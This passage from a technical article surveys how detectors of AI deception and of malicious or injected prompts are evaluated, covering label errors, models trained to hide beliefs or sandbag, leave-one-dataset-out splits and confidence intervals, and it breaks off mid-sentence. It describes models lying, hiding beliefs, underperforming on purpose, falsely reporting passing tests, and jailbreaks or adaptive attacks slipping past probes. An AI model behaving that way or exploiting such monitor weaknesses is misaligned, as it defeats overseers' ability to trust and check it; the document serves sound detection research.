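Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient alone. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the label still depends on what the model believes. A model may produce a falsehood by reflex, while playing a fictional character, or because the prompt led it to believe the falsehood, so the same three difficulties apply.

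Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But then every positive example contains some written admission of deception, and any deception without one is labelled honest, so a detector that only recognised admissions would get a perfect score. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without words, or learn to leave the admissions out.

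Researchers can also install a known belief by fine-tuning, for example by training a model on many documents from an imaginary world in which some claim is true. The model doesn't always adopt the claim, particularly an implausible one, so researchers still have to check whether the model believes it. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Studying deception "in the wild" lets researchers catch an AI agent with tools doing one thing and reporting another. However, realistic settings allow more innocent explanations for such behaviour, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that, without trusted examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether this has worked, though they don't claim that it will fail.

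Their argument applies less to narrower targets. If a coding agent reports that its tests passed and the log shows that they failed, a company can label the report false without settling what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors for specific behaviours in current models may be much easier to build and still useful. But if a company tests a detector on such false reports, the results don't justify claiming that it detects scheming.

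### Test models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to build a test set that answers some of these objections. They combined fine-tuning with evidence from the chain of thought to produce 13 models, based on two versions of Qwen, that hide something when asked about it directly. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics, but only when the question is in English.

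To make each model, they wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, generated about 2,000 questions, and collected the original model's answers under those instructions. A second model edited the answers for consistency. They then removed the instructions and trained the original model on the edited answers, so that it would show the behaviour unprompted.

They checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But the training had included written reasoning, so the models might have learned to recite the belief without acting on it. Second, they therefore gave six of the 13 models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models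 acted on the intended belief in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen version and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. A model can often answer such questions without using the belief, so we shouldn't expect perfect scores.

On these models, most lie detectors performed far worse than on models that had been told to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, for which 0.5 is chance. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on follow-up questions had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies from the trained models. A prompted classifier that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but they warn that this result is partly an artefact because they kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

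Verifying that a model is lying requires detecting the lie, so a verified test set can contain only lies that some method can detect. The test set also favours detectors that use the same evidence as the verification. Where they can, evaluators should verify labels with evidence that the detector doesn't see. For a cyber-attack, this evidence could be what the user did afterwards.

Earlier test models often lacked even this much verification. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found that the creators of three had checked only the models' behaviour. Many of the models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which, before any special training, wrongly confessed to hidden goals or similar behaviour on four of 22 questions. If a detector fails on one of these models, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

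Other researchers in the field share the concern about labels. *Did you lie?* appeared four months after a workshop where the research organisation FAR.AI asked about 25 researchers to vote on principles for evaluating deception detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five that they considered essential:

- explain how the labels were established and what counts as ground truth;
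- state the assumptions that would make the method fail if they stopped holding;
- report how well the method transfers to data unlike its training data;
- say exactly what it is supposed to detect, such as intent to deceive or known falsehoods;
- describe the inputs used in the test, including whether the model was told to lie.

The vote shows what a small group of specialists expects, but it doesn't show that these rules produce better detectors. But most of the rules take only a few paragraphs to follow, and they also suit other kinds of detector. The participants doubted that datasets of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or of simple lies told on instruction were informative, because they thought such datasets were too easy or too unlike realistic deception. Their favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another tries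 to catch it. The first team knows what the model did, so the label doesn't depend on what the model believes.

### Auditing the labels

Hopkins and Khullar's team first labelled lies by simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. They then gave GPT-5 the transcripts and all the background information and asked it to judge each case again. About 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, which the team describes as a model favouring its own earlier outputs despite contrary evidence.

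The sycophancy labels show how such errors can arise. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question by chance. Suppose that, over 1,000 questions, a model changes 50 answers towards the user's opinion and 50 away from it by chance, and changes another 30 towards it to please the user. A rule that labels every change towards the user's opinion as sycophantic produces 80 positive labels, of which 50 are wrong. Subtracting the 50 changes away from the user's opinion gives a good estimate of how many answers were sycophantic, but it doesn't identify which ones, so it can't provide the individual labels needed to test a detector.

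GPT-5's labels may also be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues compared them with one person's judgements on only five to ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the person on all ten examples of sycophancy, eight of ten factual lies, and seven of ten misleading explanations. A judge that agreed with the person 60% of the time would still match at least eight of ten labels about one time in six. The comparison also left out self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels. Some of the changes may come from a difference in definitions. The researchers define a lie as a statement the model knows is false, but they told GPT-5 to judge content without inferring intent, and their list of lies included exaggeration and evasion.

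Unreliable labels make the researchers' main result harder to interpret. Their detectors hardly beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and one explanation they offer is that some of the examples labelled as lies weren't lies.

Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues audited Harm Pressure, the dataset with the bioweapon questions, by asking a model without refusal training whether it agreed with the official answers. It disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lying and 13% of those labelled as honest, probably because models change their answers more often when a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, and the dataset counts certain changes as lies. The auditing model also makes mistakes, but when the researchers checked some of the underlying questions by hand, they found a similarly high error rate.

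### How a few wrong labels distort the TPR

When attacks are rare, mislabelling harmless conversations as attacks does the most damage, because even a tiny share of the harmless conversations can outnumber the real attacks. Suppose the team combines its 50 expert-written attacks with 1,000 real conversations that all happen to be harmless. The detector catches 30 of the 50 attacks, so its true TPR on this set is 60%. It also flags 2% of the harmless conversations.

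The people labelling the real conversations are 99% accurate, so they wrongly mark ten as attacks. The test set now appears to contain 60 attacks. If the ten are ordinary conversations that someone mislabelled by accident, the detector flags 2% of them, or 0.2 on average, and the measured TPR is

(30 + 0.2) / (50 + 10) ≈ 50%

The labellers may instead have reacted to alarming words that also mislead the detector. If it flags nine of the ten, the measured TPR is

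(30 + 9) / (50 + 10) = 65%

The same number of wrong labels can therefore make the detector look worse or better than it is. In general, with P real attacks and W harmless conversations labelled as attacks,

measured TPR = (P · TPR + W · q) / (P + W)

where q is the share of the W mislabelled conversations that the detector flags. If the team used only random traffic, P would be about 0.1 and W still about 10. With accidental labelling errors, the measured TPR would then be around 2.6%, a figure that says almost nothing about attacks.

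Mistakes in the other direction matter much less here. If the team labelled one real attack as harmless, the FPR would change by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The team can fix most of this with little work by having an expert reread every real conversation labelled as an attack, which means about ten conversations rather than 1,000. The expert should not reread only the attacks that the detector missed, because this would correct the label errors that lower the measured TPR and leave those that raise it. In the example with a measured TPR of 65%, such a check would correct one wrong label, leave the other nine, and raise the figure to 66%.

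### Leaving out the difficult cases

Evaluators can get more certain labels by discarding examples that are hard to judge, but this also makes the test easier. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 and give its confidence in the rating. They dropped conversations with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8 from both the training and test data, so their reported AUROC measures how well the probes separate clear cases.

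An invented calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 30% of harmful and 30% of harmless conversations are borderline. Because AUROC compares pairs of conversations, the evaluator can work it out separately for each kind of pair:

| Pair | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 49% | 0.98 |
| One clear, one borderline | 42% | 0.85 |
| Both borderline | 9% | 0.60 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.89 |

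A test without borderline conversations would report 0.98, while the detector's AUROC on everything is 0.89.

Leaving out such cases is reasonable, because it is unfair to count the detector's answer as an error when experts can't agree on a label. McKenzie and colleagues also found substantial agreement between human labels and GPT-4o's on the cases that remained. But the detector will still have to score borderline conversations in use, so it is better to keep them in a separate group and report how often the detector flags them, which doesn't require deciding who is right.

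Balancing the classes, as McKenzie's team did, also discards harmless examples that would help to measure a low FPR. One of their test sets has only 86 conversations between doctors and patients. Of these, 43 are low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.3%, and the set is too small to measure an FPR of 1%. The invented team should keep all its harmless conversations, however few attacks it has.

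### Clues that deployment lacks

A test can also be too easy because its positives contain textual clues that real cases won't have. If an evaluator instructs a model to underperform and then gives a probe the whole transcript, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the underperformance. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

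The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. For sandbagging, the probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts. For bias, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. The simplest explanation is that the probes had mostly been detecting text about sandbagging. But Smith's team points out that a model trained to give worse answers may do so without intending to, and then there may be no internal sign of intent for a probe to detect. The 0.89 was therefore a poor guide to how well the probes detect sandbagging that a model doesn't mention, but the 0.51 doesn't prove that probes can't detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

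Single words can be clues too. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A score that low means the probes still separated the two groups but ranked them in reverse, since probes that had only lost information would score about 0.5. The removal may therefore have introduced a new clue. The study also uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same vocabulary, which make a cleaner test.

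Format can have the same effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that seemed to detect when a model recognises it is being tested. When the researchers varied the format of the prompts separately from their purpose, the probes responded mostly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks.

An easy way to look for such clues is to train a simple classifier on word counts alone and run it on the same test. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the test may be measuring vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues did this, and their probe clearly outperformed the word-based classifier, so word counts alone can't explain the probe's results. But individual words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

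The invented team's main test contains a clue of this kind, because experts wrote all the attacks and ordinary users wrote the harmless conversations. A detector could score well by recognising tidy, well-informed prose. To check for this, the team asks the same experts to write 50 harmless conversations about security in the same style. If the detector flags these much more often than users' questions on the same subjects, part of its measured TPR probably comes from recognising the experts' style.

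## Holding out whole sources instead of random examples

Before labelling any real traffic, the hypothetical team can use its public data to test how well the detector handles unfamiliar prompts. The four datasets differ in origin, format and wording. If the team trains the detector on three and tests it on the fourth, the test prompts come from a source that was not in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation repeats this with each dataset held out in turn.

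### The procedure

Given K sources D_1 to D_K:

1. Delete prompts that occur in more than one source, and merge sources that share a template.
2. Set one source, D_i, aside.
3. Train on the other K − 1 sources, choosing the threshold and every other setting without looking at D_i.
4. Run the detector on D_i and compute its TPR and FPR, or whichever of the two the labels allow.
5. Put D_i back and repeat from step 2 with the next source.
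6. Report the result for each source as well as the average.

The invented team gets these results:

| Held-out dataset | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 | 71% | – |
| B | 0 | 700 | – | 9% |
| C | 250 | 150 | 88% | 4% |
| D | 150 | 150 | 58% | 12% |

With a random split, the TPR was 95% and the FPR was 2%. The difference between C and D is as informative as the drop, because the assistant's traffic is a fifth source and the team can't tell in advance which of the other four it will resemble.

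The team will train the final detector on all four datasets before launching it, so LODO tests the method for building a detector rather than the final detector itself, and it does so with less training data. Without dataset A, the detector trains on only 400 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, so part of the fall from 95% to 71% may come from having fewer examples rather than from A's prompts being unfamiliar. To check whether it does, the team can train another detector on 400 harmful prompts drawn at random from all four datasets and test it on the prompts from A that it wasn't trained on.

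Step 1 is easy to skip. Fomin's study of malicious-prompt detectors used 18 public datasets and merged two of them because both asked the model to guard the same password. It also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, and that all of these duplicated prompts were harmless. If such copies stay in, a LODO detector is tested on some prompts it was trained on.

### Other ways to split the data

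The same procedure works with other units in place of datasets, and each answers a different question about deployment.

| Held-out unit | How will the detector do on... |
|---|---|
| Random examples | more prompts from the same sources? |
| Groups of near-duplicates | new prompts from the same sources, rather than variants of old ones? |
| A dataset | familiar kinds of attack from unfamiliar people or tools? |
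| An attack category | a technique missing from the training data? |
| A type of harm | a kind of misuse missing from the training data? |
| A time period | the attacks that arrive some months after training? |
| A writing style | the same requests in unfamiliar wording? |

*Gate AI* (2026) evaluates one detector on 16 public benchmarks and compares several ways of splitting the data. Its headline result comes from a random split by row. A parallel run keeps near-duplicates, and prompts derived from the same parent prompt, on the same side of the split. The difference between the two results shows how much the detector gains from having seen close variants of the test prompts during training. The paper also uses leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation as a further check.

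A detector can do much worse when a whole attack category is held out than when a single dataset is. Under LODO, Fomin's detector was right on 71.1% of direct requests for harmful content, which came from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. When Fomin removed both from training, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The two datasets closely resemble each other, so LODO had always left one much like the test set in the training data. For jailbreaks and for hidden instructions, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than removing one dataset.

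A detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden system prompt did far better on this kind of test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that when each of four attack families was left out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from a random split of the same collection. A detector that had learned to recognise that collection and flagged everything else would have scored just as well. Holding out a harmless source along with each attack family would rule this out.

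LODO requires K training runs, which take minutes each for a probe but can take too much compute for a fine-tuned guard model. The evaluator can instead train once and test on a few datasets chosen in advance, each representing one kind of shift. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses one dataset for instructions hidden in documents and another, NotInject, for harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) has three fixed test sets, one of which pairs attacks with NotInject's harmless prompts. A poor score on such a set is easy to interpret, but the evaluator has to guess beforehand which shifts matter.

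Fixed test sets also suit a detector that a team has bought or downloaded and can't retrain. The evaluator then has to check whether the supplier trained on the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) did this for prompt-injection detectors by measuring the overlap directly.

### Testing on later attacks

A time split trains on data from before a certain date and tests on later data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A random split would have mixed later jailbreaks into the training data and hidden the rise.

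The dates are partly simulated, because AI companies don't publish their users' attacks. Piet and colleagues took 76 distinct jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the ones that worked. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts, and paired each with a different harmful question. This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts.

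Popular jailbreaks kept their votes, so the ones the detector had trained on could turn up again months later. The 5.5% is therefore an average over old and new jailbreaks. As a hypothetical example, if nine in ten of the later prompts reused old jailbreaks and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have to miss about 53% of the new ones to reach 5.5% overall. An evaluator should therefore report separate results for attacks that first appeared after the training date. The average is still the right figure for estimating total misses, provided real users reuse old jailbreaks at the same rate.

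A time split also does not remove source shortcuts. In every month, the jailbreaks came mainly from websites and forums that collected them, and the harmless queries came from WildChat, a set of logged chatbot conversations. A detector that had learned to tell these sources apart would do well in both February and December.

A time split also doesn't cover changes that didn't happen during the period. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged version. But the retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset.

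### Fomin's comparison of random splits and LODO

Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and published his study as a workshop paper in February 2026. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary text. He recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message in each prompt and trained a linear probe on them.

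He then compared LODO with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUROCs are:

| Language model | Cross-validation | LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

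The four look equally good under cross-validation but clearly different under LODO, so the first column would not help the invented team choose a model for its probe.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of a dataset of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of a dataset of emails from the energy company Enron.

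Results varied most on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompts in which a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of them, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. The prompts are all built the same way, so their scores probably move together, and a modest change can push nearly all of them across the threshold. A small design choice had a similar effect on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, where the Llama probe's detection rate fell from 71.4% to 29.1% when Fomin read the activations four tokens later.

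### How sources with a single label help a shortcut

After the merger, 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label (six malicious, five harmless), so under a random split a detector can classify their prompts just by recognising the source. His source classifier was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the original 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, many of which seem to match recognisable concepts.

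LODO removes the benefit of recognising the test dataset, but it can also teach the detector a misleading association between a type of text and a label. All of LLMail's emails are malicious, and all of Enron's are harmless. When Enron is held out, most of the emails left in training contain attacks, which may be why the probe flagged so many harmless ones. When LLMail is held out, the Enron emails left in training can teach the probe that emails are harmless. Real traffic would contain both kinds, so some of these errors may result from how the benchmark was put together and might not occur in deployment.

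One-label datasets can't explain the whole gap, though. Fomin also compared the two methods on five mixed datasets, leaving out a sixth that was 95% malicious. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation.

To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much of its weight each one keeps when a dataset leaves the training data. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the retention is

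r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which drops to 0.1 when one set of emails is left out but barely changes when any other dataset is. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, which is below Fomin's cut-off of 0.5, so it counts as a shortcut. By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama and 44% with Gemma. The share for Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7, so the exact percentages mean little.

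Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is useless in deployment either. Only InjecAgent contains attacks in tool responses, so a feature that detects those attacks could lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is held out of training. When Fomin deleted the 14 suspected shortcuts from the Llama probe, its average LODO AUROC fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

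### Seven remedies that didn't work

Fomin tried seven ways of improving the LODO results, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
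| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Delete 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack. For example, the format of a tool response marks a prompt as coming from InjecAgent, but it also indicates to the detector that the text came from a tool and shouldn't contain instructions.

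Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so more careful tuning might improve their results. All seven methods reuse the same 18 datasets, so the experiment doesn't test whether new kinds of training data would help.

### How reliable is the gap?

The LODO figure of 0.912 is a pooled AUROC. Fomin trained a separate probe for each held-out dataset, combined all their scores, and calculated how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one. He had to pool the scores because AUROC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, and most of his datasets contain only one kind. But pooling compares scores from different probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

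Suppose the invented team's detector learns only how common harmful prompts are in its training data, and gives every prompt that share as its score. With dataset A held out, it trains on 400 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, so it gives every harmful prompt in A a score of 400/1,400 ≈ 0.29. With dataset B held out, it trains on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so it gives every harmless prompt in B a score of 1,000/1,300 ≈ 0.77. Across these two datasets, every harmless prompt scores higher than every harmful one, so the pooled AUROC is 0, although a detector that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones should get 0.5.

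This effect would make the LODO AUROC too low and the gap too large. Fomin gave the two labels equal weight in training, which should remove most of it. Other differences between the probes could still bias the gap in either direction. For example, if the probes trained without a malicious dataset happened to give higher scores overall, the pooled AUROC would be too high and the gap too small. Cross-validation also pools scores from several probes, but each trains on a random four-fifths of the same data, so their scores should be on nearly the same scale.

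Scores seem to differ between datasets. The threshold that gave the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. One of the datasets at 0.01 is BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging nearly everything works well. But the other, deepset, is only 37% malicious. Its low threshold could be an artefact of the separate training, or any probe may give deepset's prompts low scores, which would be a real weakness in a deployed detector with one threshold.

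Evaluators can avoid the problem by holding out one malicious and one harmless dataset together, so that a single detector scores both. Fomin's data would allow 30 such pairs. For datasets that contain both malicious and harmless examples, evaluators can compute an AUROC within each. Fomin's within-dataset AUROCs under LODO ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. Mismatched scales are unlikely to explain the low AUROC on BIPIA, because each of these AUROCs comes from a single probe.

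A smaller problem is that, for the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer to read by comparing LODO accuracy. This uses the test results to pick a setting, which step 3 of the procedure rules out, and it makes the gap look too small.

Fomin also compared ordinary and LODO accuracy on each of the six datasets that have an official test set. The differences ranged from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on jayavibhav. Here the two accuracies come from different prompts, because the ordinary figure uses the official test set and the LODO figure uses the prompts in his benchmark, which he capped at 10,000 for most datasets. For the password-extraction dataset, the official test set has 27,728 prompts and the benchmark has 10,114.

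If one collection is easier than the other, some of the difference in scores comes from difficulty rather than from holding out the source. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of easy prompts and 60% of difficult ones. The same detector would score 95.1% on a collection with 90% easy prompts and 79.5% on one with 50%, a difference of 15.6 points. The mismatch could also hide a gap if the official test set were the harder one. For deepset, chance alone could explain the 2.5-point difference, because the official test set has only 116 prompts.

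Running both detectors on the same prompts would fix this problem. The 12.5-point figure for mixed datasets shouldn't be affected, because it compares LODO with cross-validation. It supports the conclusion that random splits overstate performance on this benchmark, even if the size of the gap in AUROC is uncertain.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues held out types of behaviour instead of datasets. They trained versions of Gemma 3 to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, using about 5,000 examples from half of their lie types, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, hardly better than prompting the model before this training.

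Most of the improvement came in the first 400 training examples, and training on more types of lie didn't extend it to unfamiliar types. Transfer depended on how similar the situations looked. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do a task with ASCII text worked fairly well on deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay.

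An audit changed a quarter of this study's labels, but unreliable labels can't easily explain the gap on their own. Random errors would also have lowered the score on familiar types, which was 0.95. Systematic errors are a more plausible explanation. If the labels wrongly counted every agreement with the user as a lie, a detector could learn to spot agreement, do well on similar examples, and fail on other types.

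Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which Hopkins and colleagues cite, had already found that detectors failed to generalise across types of lie. One possible explanation for such results was that detectors had trained on lies the model hadn't written itself. Hopkins and colleagues used the models' own lies and still found poor transfer, so that can't be the only cause. Cooney and colleagues found a comparable drop when they moved from lies told on instruction to lies that a model had learned in training.

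Two studies from 2026 improved transfer, though across smaller differences between training and test data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on held-out writing styles. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer questions truthfully or falsely in styles such as pirate talk, and trained probes to tell the truthful answers from the false ones. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four held-out styles from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model.

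Most of the apparent recovery that the paper reports came with a change of layer. The paper compares this result with 0.485, the average for the 27B model's original probe under all eight styles, but that probe read a different layer. At the new probe's layer, training without any added styles already gave 0.921.

Kumar's probes may detect the instruction to lie, which is present in every style, rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the right answer despite this instruction, and the probes scored these examples just as highly as real falsehoods. When Kumar tested the 27B model's original probe on another kind of deception, from the MASK benchmark, its AUROC was 0.147, meaning that it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

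The other study restricted which parts of the activations the probe could use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on one dataset of deceptive roleplay. They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They then had a language model describe how the examples at the two ends of each direction differed and rate how well that difference would carry over to new situations. They kept the 19 directions that got the top rating in two separate runs and trained the probe on those alone.

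On a test where a model conceals insider trading in a report, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, and a third test had little room for improvement. The method used no labels from the test datasets, so a team with no deployment labels could copy it. Yoo and Skapars also used test-set labels to search for the best directions, and reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. They describe these figures as upper limits because a real user wouldn't have the labels, but the results do show that the training data contains directions that transfer much better. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

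These results are consistent with the failure that Hopkins and colleagues found. Varying the style of examples while keeping the kind of lie the same can train a detector to ignore style without helping it detect other kinds of lies. Before collecting more varied training data, a team should therefore hold out examples that differ from the training data in the way it expects deployment data to differ, and check that the added variety improves detection on them.

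### Where LODO stops being informative

Public datasets may resemble each other more than they resemble deployment. The invented team's four sources differ in wording and subject, but every prompt is in English, has a single turn and is at most 900 tokens long. No split of these sources can test the probe on a 50,000-token conversation, so the probe could get excellent LODO results and still miss nearly every long attack.

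Sources with different names can also share material. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined a public collection of jailbreaks and found that the prompts from one attack method all contained essentially the same request, with different strings of characters added at the end. To test more requests, the researchers built 850 new prompts, taking 520 of the requests from AdvBench. If a detector were trained on AdvBench and tested on the new set, the test would include requests from its training data. A search for identical prompts would miss this overlap, but removing the jailbreak wording and comparing the underlying requests would reveal it.

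LODO can also be too pessimistic. Some public datasets are stranger than anything a company's users write, so a detector may fail on them and still work well in use. Fomin notes that the error can go in either direction when the datasets don't represent production traffic. Transfer can be good, as in the earlier study of high-stakes conversations, where probes trained on synthetic data lost fairly little performance on more natural conversations.

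Holding out a dataset doesn't test a detector against attackers who adapt. People wrote the held-out prompts without seeing this detector's decisions, while a real attacker can try a request, notice the block and reword it. Fomin makes the same point and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The invented team can use LODO to choose between two versions of its probe, but it needs people to try to beat the chosen version to get evidence about determined attackers.

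## How uncertain a score from few labelled examples is

The hypothetical team runs its probe on the 50 expert-written attacks, and the probe catches 45. The measured TPR is 90%, but another 50 attacks by the same experts could easily have given 84% or 94%. The true rate is the share of attacks the probe would catch if the experts kept writing them indefinitely. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

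### An interval for a single rate

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, works well for small test sets. If the detector catches a share p̂ of n attacks, the interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) · √(4n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the invented team, p̂ is 0.9 and n is 50, so the interval is

(0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077 ≈ 0.79 to 0.96

The formula is derived by finding the true rates that are compatible with the measured rate. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate has a standard error (its typical distance from θ) of √(θ(1 − θ)/n) and usually lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ. The measured TPR of 90% is 1.96 standard errors above a true TPR of 78.6%, for which the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors below a true TPR of 95.7%, for which it is 2.9 points. The interval contains every rate between these two.

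Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which uses the measured rate in the standard error instead of the true rate. Here it gives 82% to 98%. If the probe had caught all 50 attacks, the formula would give 100% to 100%, even though 50 successes don't prove that the probe never misses. The Wilson interval would be 93% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is guaranteed to contain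 the true value at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. For a score of 45 out of 50, it runs from 78% to 97%.

Miller (2024) recommends the simple formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but is mostly thinking of evaluations with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works at that size. A team with 50 attacks should use the Wilson interval instead, and using it for larger test sets too has no downside.

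An interval can also help to interpret a published result. Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 54% on the 35 AgentDojo attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of 38% to 70%. Its score on a curated set was 85%, far outside this range, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for wrong labels or for real attackers who write differently from the people who made the test.

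### When the detector raises no false alarms

Suppose the probe flags none of 300 harmless conversations. Its measured FPR is 0%, but a detector with a small FPR would often get the same result. If the true FPR is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

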